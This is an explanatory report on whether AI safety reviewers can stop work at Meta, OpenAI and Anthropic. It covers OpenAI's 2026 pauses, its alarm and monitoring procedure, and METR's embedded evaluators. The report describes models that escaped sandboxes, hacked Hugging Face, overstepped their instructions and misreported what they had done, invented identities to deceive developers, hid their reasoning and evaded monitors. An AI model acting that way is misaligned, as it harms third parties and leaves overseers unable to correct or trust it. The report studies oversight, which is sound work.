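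The reviewers might also do better with less to read. With a tenth of the updates, they could spend ten times as long on each and perhaps catch all 30 harmful ones, so the system would need to stop only ten of the rest. The plan could work if the system sorts updates well, and Meta could test this by giving reviewers a random sample of the updates the system had approved.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, including those of some reviewers, after automating most of their cases. Business Insider reported that the company told staff it needed fewer people in some roles because it had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process.

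### Employees who fear the unreleased models

By late 2026, safety fears had spread well beyond review teams. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it.

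Employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal use. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and she mentions no vote or veto that would let employees block a release.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the company's delay in pretraining and said Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In both cases, the companies' leaders still make the decision.

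Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of employees, and the most worried people have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies' leaders have said similar things in public. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". These executives evidently know about the objection, whereas Google's leaders in 2023 may never have seen their reviewers' recommendation.

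Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

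## OpenAI's safety committee and its pauses of 2026

An OpenAI committee can halt a release even if the company's executives want to go ahead, so on paper it has a binding veto. OpenAI stopped or held back its own work at least five times between July and September 2026, but it announced these stops as company decisions and didn't say who had proposed or ordered them. They would be evidence that a veto works only if strong reviewers caused them, and they could instead have come from cautious executives.

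### Who can stop what

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are in fields such as hacking and biology. High is the second-highest level and Critical is the highest. Three groups deal with the results:

| Group | Role | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews test results and makes recommendations | None of its own |
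| Company leaders | Decide what to do about the recommendations | Full |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety for the board | Can halt a release |

This description of the advisory group's role comes from a summary in the Longterm Wiki and matches the plan OpenAI announced in 2023. The group's members are close to the tests but can only advise. The safety committee can refuse a release, but its members probably depend on OpenAI's staff for most of what they know about a model.

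### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted a new structure that would make it easier to raise capital and earn a profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in October, after OpenAI made formal commitments. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, describes the ones that concern safety:

- Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.
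- The new for-profit corporation is formally under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit's.
- Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit board as an observer and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions.

Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements may mainly make those powers harder to remove, since OpenAI would have to go back on a commitment to two states. Members of Boeing's certification unit have stronger outside support, because the FAA can take part in individual decisions. O'Brien doesn't mention a similar role for the attorneys general.

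Altman left the committee in 2024, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Three of its four members sit on OpenAI's board, so no manager at the company can cut their pay for refusing a release, but as directors they share responsibility for its business.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Its four members have other jobs and would struggle to keep up without staff. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, later that month, with another Astra model due in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

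It is also a little unclear how strong the committee's power is. O'Brien writes that it can halt a release, but Kolter himself said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and an executive can turn down a request. Kolter may only have been speaking politely, but the difference would matter a great deal in a dispute.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help staff speak frankly to the committee, but the committee could still tell outsiders a little more by publishing a yearly count of delays and required changes, without naming any model. Calvin said nobody could yet tell whether the commitments would be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

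### Five stops in three months

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. The pauses that followed affected several stages of OpenAI's work. Three of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason it gave | What ended the stop |
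|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, apparently from July | The Hugging Face incident and fast-growing abilities | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | From August 7 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Each job could resume once it met the controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Need for more evidence of safe behaviour | New safety and security requirements |
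| Training of the latest models | September 25 to October 23 | Agents' behaviour on government websites | Tighter security and no internet access during training |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced September 28 | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI dropped the release |

Only the last of these concerned the release of a finished model, which O'Brien says the committee can halt. The other four concerned training and internal work. The committee may have advised on them, but if its power covers only releases, someone else must have ordered them.

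The government doesn't seem to have ordered the pauses either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the August delay. In September, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

### Which rule stopped the work on Astra

OpenAI announced the August 7 restrictions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

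OpenAI hadn't yet shown that Astra could do either, so it acted before it knew, as it would have to under a binding veto. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls, and Axios reported that the framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This is the clearest case of the five in which a written rule led to a stop.

Someone still had to decide that the rule applied. OpenAI credited its internal tests and "expert assessments" but didn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud OpenAI was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). He evidently agreed with the decision but didn't say that he or his colleagues had made it.

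The cause of the two-week pause is harder to establish. When OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework committed the company to pausing development if a model became Critical. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July, and OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. If the pause began in July, the Critical rule can't have triggered it, because OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until August 6.

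Most likely, a security incident led to the first pause, and the framework led to the restrictions of August 7. Reviewers can hold executives to a rule that requires a specific action at a certain threshold. Executives may decide to stop after an incident, but the incident doesn't give reviewers the right to make them stop.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman giving a broader reason, that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt its models' abilities were outstripping its progress on safety. He also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. His wording, "if we felt", leaves the judgement to an unspecified "we", presumably Altman and his colleagues.

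OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. It kept the largest run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of safe behaviour, and it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI was therefore still working out the conditions for restarting during the pause, and it then decided for itself that it had met them. That may be hard to avoid when a danger is new, but a review team with a veto would need a say in both setting the conditions and judging whether they had been met.

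OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. In its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, it stressed that it hadn't paused all research, all training or any product that customers were using. It also moved safety research into the new, more secure systems first, a kind of priority that the superalignment team never had.

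### Half an hour to clear an alarm

The August changes included one rule that resembles Toyota's andon cord. Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing, and they watch Astra whenever it uses tools at all. As OpenAI describes it, an alarm goes through four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
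2. The investigators look at the model's actions and its written reasoning for signs of break-ins, data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards.
3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes.
4. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

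Doubt therefore leads to a pause. Nobody has to prove that the model was doing something dangerous, and the people on call don't have to persuade an executive first. Of OpenAI's published procedures, this one comes closest to letting reviewers stop work themselves.

The rule should also cause fairly little delay. Suppose the system raises 100 such alarms in a year, the teams clear 80 of them in time, and each of the other 20 stops a run for six hours. Even if 19 of those 20 turn out to be false, the stops would total 120 hours, compared with 336 for the two-week pause. The monitoring itself is a greater burden, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. A job that needs 10,000 processors would need roughly 2,000 more for its monitors.

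An alarm may take up to an hour to stop anything, though, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. The research team whose run would be paused is also one of the three teams on call. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the researchers call an alarm false and the safety staff disagree, or who may restart a run after a pause. "Expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause". If a research leader can restart the run the same evening, the safety staff have much less power than the rule suggests, like the deckhand whose stop lasts only until the person in charge of the platform decides otherwise.

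The monitors can also miss problems, in which case nobody will pause the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. However, people had asked the model to hide in these tests, and OpenAI found it less likely overall to break safety rules.

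### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released the model two days later. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the framework prohibits deploying models with a critical risk, though this may mean the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the framework. Reaching the highest level of danger delayed the release but didn't prevent it, and the length of the delay depended on OpenAI's own view of its safeguards.

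OpenAI had some good evidence for that view. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

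The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was less reassured. It reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in the real world, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

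The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that OpenAI's pre-release tests missed something important. A reviewer with a veto who had seen only OpenAI's results might well have approved the model too.

The safety overview also mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A model apparently has to pass tests of its behaviour before OpenAI's own staff can use it. This creates a stopping point between training and release, the stage that Stix and colleagues worried about most. The overview doesn't specify who sets the pass mark or whether a senior person can waive it.

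### The second pause in training

By September, Altman was talking publicly and privately about slowing down. At an all-staff meeting, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI would have lost less ground by pausing if its rivals had paused too.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents didn't appear to have exposed any private information. A few hours after the disclosure, the company chose on its own to pause training of its latest models.

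OpenAI told Condon it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition was much vaguer than the security criteria Anthropic set for the teams it moved to security work. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier model training.

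The second pause lasted four weeks, twice as long as the first. It also led to a specific change that outsiders can understand, since a model without internet access can't reach a government website. But the incidents happened in the summer, and training stopped only after OpenAI had made them public, so embarrassment may have played a part along with caution. Condon doesn't report who made the decision.

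### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days into that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day.

According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it honestly reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model tended to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. The two faults are worse in combination, because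 a user can't easily correct a model that oversteps and then hides it. Gangwar reports that people had expected GPT-6.1 to be especially good at working without human help, which would have made both faults more dangerous.

The stop was late and expensive because OpenAI had already trained the model and planned its launch, and it lost a new product the day before DevDay, its developer conference. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also considers the suspicion that OpenAI was only trying to make its technology sound powerful. He thinks many of those involved sincerely believe in the dangers, and points out that investors had been reacting badly to such news, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

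OpenAI didn't lose everything it had spent. It said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1. If the new version needed more reinforcement learning, the September pause left only three or four weeks for it. An executive deciding about GPT-6.1 may therefore have weighed the danger against a delay of a month or two, which is a much easier choice than giving up a model for good.

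### Reviewers or executives

The decision on GPT-6.1 looks the most like a reviewer's stop, because the stated reason was a safety test result and Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it to the press. When Google launched Bard, by contrast, the reviewers' recommendation to block it reportedly disappeared from the document before the decision. But Jain could have made the GPT-6.1 decision, recommended it to Altman, or simply been the best person to explain it. The Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release under the power it confirmed in 2025. Jackson attributes the decision to OpenAI and doesn't describe any executive who wanted to release the model and was overruled.

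Without such a disagreement, the case can't show that OpenAI's reviewers hold an effective veto. If Jain and Altman both thought the model unfit for release, the outcome would have been the same even if Jain had only been an adviser. It's still unknown whether any executive wanted to go ahead in any of the five cases.

The risk that more staff would leave may also have influenced the decisions. By mid-August, OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work there had recently left. Axios gives no reasons for their departures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right, safety staff had some power over executives that isn't written into any framework, because OpenAI would find them hard to replace. But reviewers who use this power by quitting can't review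 the next model.

Jackson praises the decision on GPT-6.1 but doesn't think OpenAI should be the one to make it. A company has a strong financial interest in offering the best model, and its rivals may rush ahead while it waits. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, was more positive about the August pause. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

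OpenAI could show which of those it was, without revealing how its models work, by publishing the date and content of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on each model, who made the decision, and whether the committee reviewed it. If the group had recommended against GPT-6.1 while executives were still preparing the launch, outsiders would have good evidence that reviewers can change a decision at OpenAI. If the executives had also objected and the committee had halted the release anyway, outsiders would have evidence of a working veto.

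## Anthropic's outside evaluators, who have access but no veto

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have desks inside Anthropic. They can publish their conclusions about the company's risks, but they can't stop an experiment, a training run or a release.

### What the six may see and publish

In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. He wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started.

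The six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Nolan (2026) had reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. That is a fair description of their conclusions, but Anthropic still has some control over how convincing they look because it can have evidence removed.

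METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from Anthropic, but AI companies give it free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models.

Either side can end the arrangement. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep METR. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could honour that pledge with other evaluators, and it already works with two, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would cover embedded evaluators, which could take this choice away from the company.

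### METR's verdicts before November

METR was examining Anthropic well before METR staff began working inside the company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR didn't find that the risk was high, and Anthropic went on developing new models.

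Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a later report for METR under older and weaker terms. They had only the internal version of Anthropic's report to go on, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

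The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their judgment that the risk is low may not hold for long, because Anthropic's models keep improving.

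A veto would have put the burden of proof on the company, so an argument that was "far from adequate" would have been a reason for a hold, even though METR thought the risk was probably low.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's largest investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It ran from August 12 to October 29. Because it began before Amodei's promise, it shows only roughly how the new arrangement will work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year's work for one person.

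Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Test scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The rest of METR's evidence is therefore needed to explain why it settled on a figure near two.

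METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since a public guide to faster AI research would make the problem worse. But the information is also commercially valuable, which makes the reason convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider can't check whether each redaction was necessary.

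METR had negotiated some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know that something is missing, which Google's leaders may not have known when they approved Bard.

The cuts were also much heavier than before. For a review in March, METR (2026) received an Anthropic report with only five passages that were missing from the public version. By the autumn, METR was looking at training data and scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic had far more that it wanted to keep from competitors. If that pattern continues, METR's conclusions will be better informed as its access grows, but fewer people will be able to check them.

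Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat an analysis of redacted data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR admitted readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

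### A fourth break-in, found while preparing files

The clearest benefit of METR's access came before METR had read anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set the tests up wrongly and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests.

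That search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering files to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

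Anthropic might have found the fourth incident eventually, but people tend to search their files more carefully when someone else is about to read them. This may be one of the main benefits of giving outside evaluators access.

If six people each read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 years of working days to read all 9.2 million. They therefore have to use AI to search the transcripts or rely on Anthropic to select what they see.

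METR's access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and internal statements. The public version of its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

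The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

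### What METR couldn't make Anthropic do

METR could publish its doubts about the threshold, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and what to do next. The company could also decline individual requests for information throughout the investigation. It seems to have used this right with restraint, since METR got more access than it expected. But an evaluator that can be refused still has to consider which requests are worth making.

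METR didn't ask for access to the unreleased models and didn't receive it. Records and interviews may have been enough for a study of research speed, but a reviewer deciding whether Anthropic's own staff could safely use a new model would want to test it.

Congress, unlike METR, could demand the redacted evidence from Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without publishing it.

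### Who can stop work at Anthropic

Inside the company, the reviewer who comes closest to having power is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer had a veto if both had to agree, but it is hard to veto one's own boss.

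Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy in November 2026, is also one of the company's founders. A founder can probably disagree with the chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee can, but presumably also has a large stake in the company's success. When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Executives normally defend company secrets, but doing so was awkward for him because he was also a safety reviewer.

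The officer also has a weaker rule to enforce than before. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and it didn't need a regulator's agreement because the policy was its own.

One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone averts only part of the harm. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But an officer can hold colleagues to a written threshold much more easily than to a chief executive's future beliefs. OpenAI restricted Astra in August under the kind of rule that Anthropic had given up.

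Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that companies loosen their rules too readily, especially before a release. He wants a company to put up with some real disadvantages before relaxing a rule, even one it has come to think is silly. He wouldn't forbid all such changes, because a company that could never relax a rule would never adopt a strict one.

Anthropic's leaders also decided on the pretraining delay, the release pause and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced on November 30. He said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and nothing in the announcement suggests that McCandlish or METR had demanded it.

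METR may still have influenced the decision, since its estimate that research had doubled in speed came out less than four weeks before it. But Amodei had already named this acceleration as his first concern in September, while METR was still collecting data. Its findings probably made it easier for him to defend a decision he was inclined to make anyway.

METR could be more useful in checking that Anthropic keeps its word. In the autumn, it received the dates on which internal models became available to most employees. With similar records, it could see whether anyone had used a new model for research before the 14 days were up. It could report a breach, but only after the model had been used.

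### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison reasonably describes where the evaluators sit and what they read, but it fails when they find something wrong, because they have no veto.

In the United States, federal banking regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. A supervisor working in the bank can't usually do these things alone, but the agency that employs her can act on what she finds. In 2018, after scandals at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its existing size, and it kept that limit until 2025. METR has no comparable agency that could act on its findings by limiting the size of Anthropic's next training run.

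| | Supervisors in a bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A government agency | A nonprofit that the company invited |
| Can the host refuse them records? | No | Yes, in the autumn investigation |
| Can they get a practice stopped? | Yes, through their agency | Only by persuasion |
| Can they publish their conclusions? | Rarely, since most findings are confidential | Yes |
| Can the host end the arrangement? | No | Yes |

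METR has an advantage over bank supervisors because it publishes its findings. Anyone can read that METR found Anthropic's case inadequate, whereas a bank's customers usually don't learn that its supervisors are worried. Publicity is METR's main way to pressure the company, and it works only if customers, employees or lawmakers care about the findings.

Reviewers who have the power to give orders may not use it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been slow to grasp the bank's problems and slow to make it fix them. Bank supervision is a better model than METR's arrangement for stopping dangerous work, but it hasn't been shown to keep reviewers from hesitating.

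Amodei offered the comparison as a precedent for letting outsiders verify a company's promises, and he didn't claim that METR could give orders. Some researchers would go further and give an embedded team the power to stop work.

### Too close, too small and removable

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the banking comparison is badly misleading. Bank regulators work for the government, but Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and much too small. Gyges wrote this in mid-September, before the team had started.

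Part of the evidence of closeness comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre it shared with people from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's funding raises a similar concern. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation that METR split off from. Gyges adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that the money was always meant for METR. The free tokens are another concern, because they are worth a lot of money even if METR refuses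 cash.

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part fairly well. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy its own tokens if Anthropic stopped supplying them. The $10 million from RAND equals about a seventh of that sum. Operational independence is more doubtful, since the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with permissions it grants.

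Neither part of the standard covers friendship. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses in its assessments any that remain. Disclosure lets readers discount a verdict, but it doesn't make it easier for an evaluator to publish something that will hurt a friend.

METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. In 2026 it found one Anthropic report inadequate in May, severely criticised another in October, and disclosed in November that the company had removed most of its best evidence. An organisation doing its friends a favour would be unlikely to write these things. But METR also agreed in October and November that the risks were low, and its finding about faster research supported what Amodei was already saying in public. It hasn't yet published a conclusion that would have forced Anthropic to give up a product.

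The objection about size is harder to answer. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands and Boeing has more than 1,000 people certifying its aircraft. METR could hire more evaluators. If each cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for about 70 of them for two years, but METR has promised to spend the money on several other projects as well. It would also have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked at AI companies or have friends there.

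Gyges considers Anthropic's power to remove METR the least of the objections, but it matters most for a veto. If METR could stop a release, Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access, unless a law or contract prevented it. So far the company has done the opposite, inviting METR in a few months after the critical review in May. Removing METR now would be embarrassing, particularly for a chief executive who wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators. That protects METR reasonably well while its criticism brings Anthropic only some bad publicity. Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to look for a different evaluator if METR blocked a major release.

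## Proposed designs for a review team with a veto in an AI lab

METR would find it hard to use a veto at Anthropic, because the company could respond by ending METR's access. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let reviewers stop AI work and make that power harder to take away. None reports a trial at an AI company, so the case for each depends on its reasoning and on how similar rules have worked elsewhere.

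### Who could stop what

Rosenbacke and colleagues would put an independent team inside each major AI company. Its members would have an employee's access, like METR's staff at Anthropic. One member, who wouldn't report to the chief executive, could also stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who can stop work and who can override a stop. A contract would give the team its power later. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies took their advice.

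*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes spreading the power much more widely. It considers a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Any staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by calling a duty officer, who would carry out the halt without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer. The officer on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

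Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power. The project could instead let staff request a halt and have a compliance team decide quickly, but even that might be too late if a model were escaping. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage from a malicious or mistaken halt. On a run with 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each, a one-hour halt would waste $20,000.

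Stix and colleagues focus on how a company uses its own models. An internal team would test each new model for signs that it covertly pursued its own goals, and an independent board would then decide which staff, if any, could use it and for what. The board could keep checking afterward, for example by reviewing each day's use.

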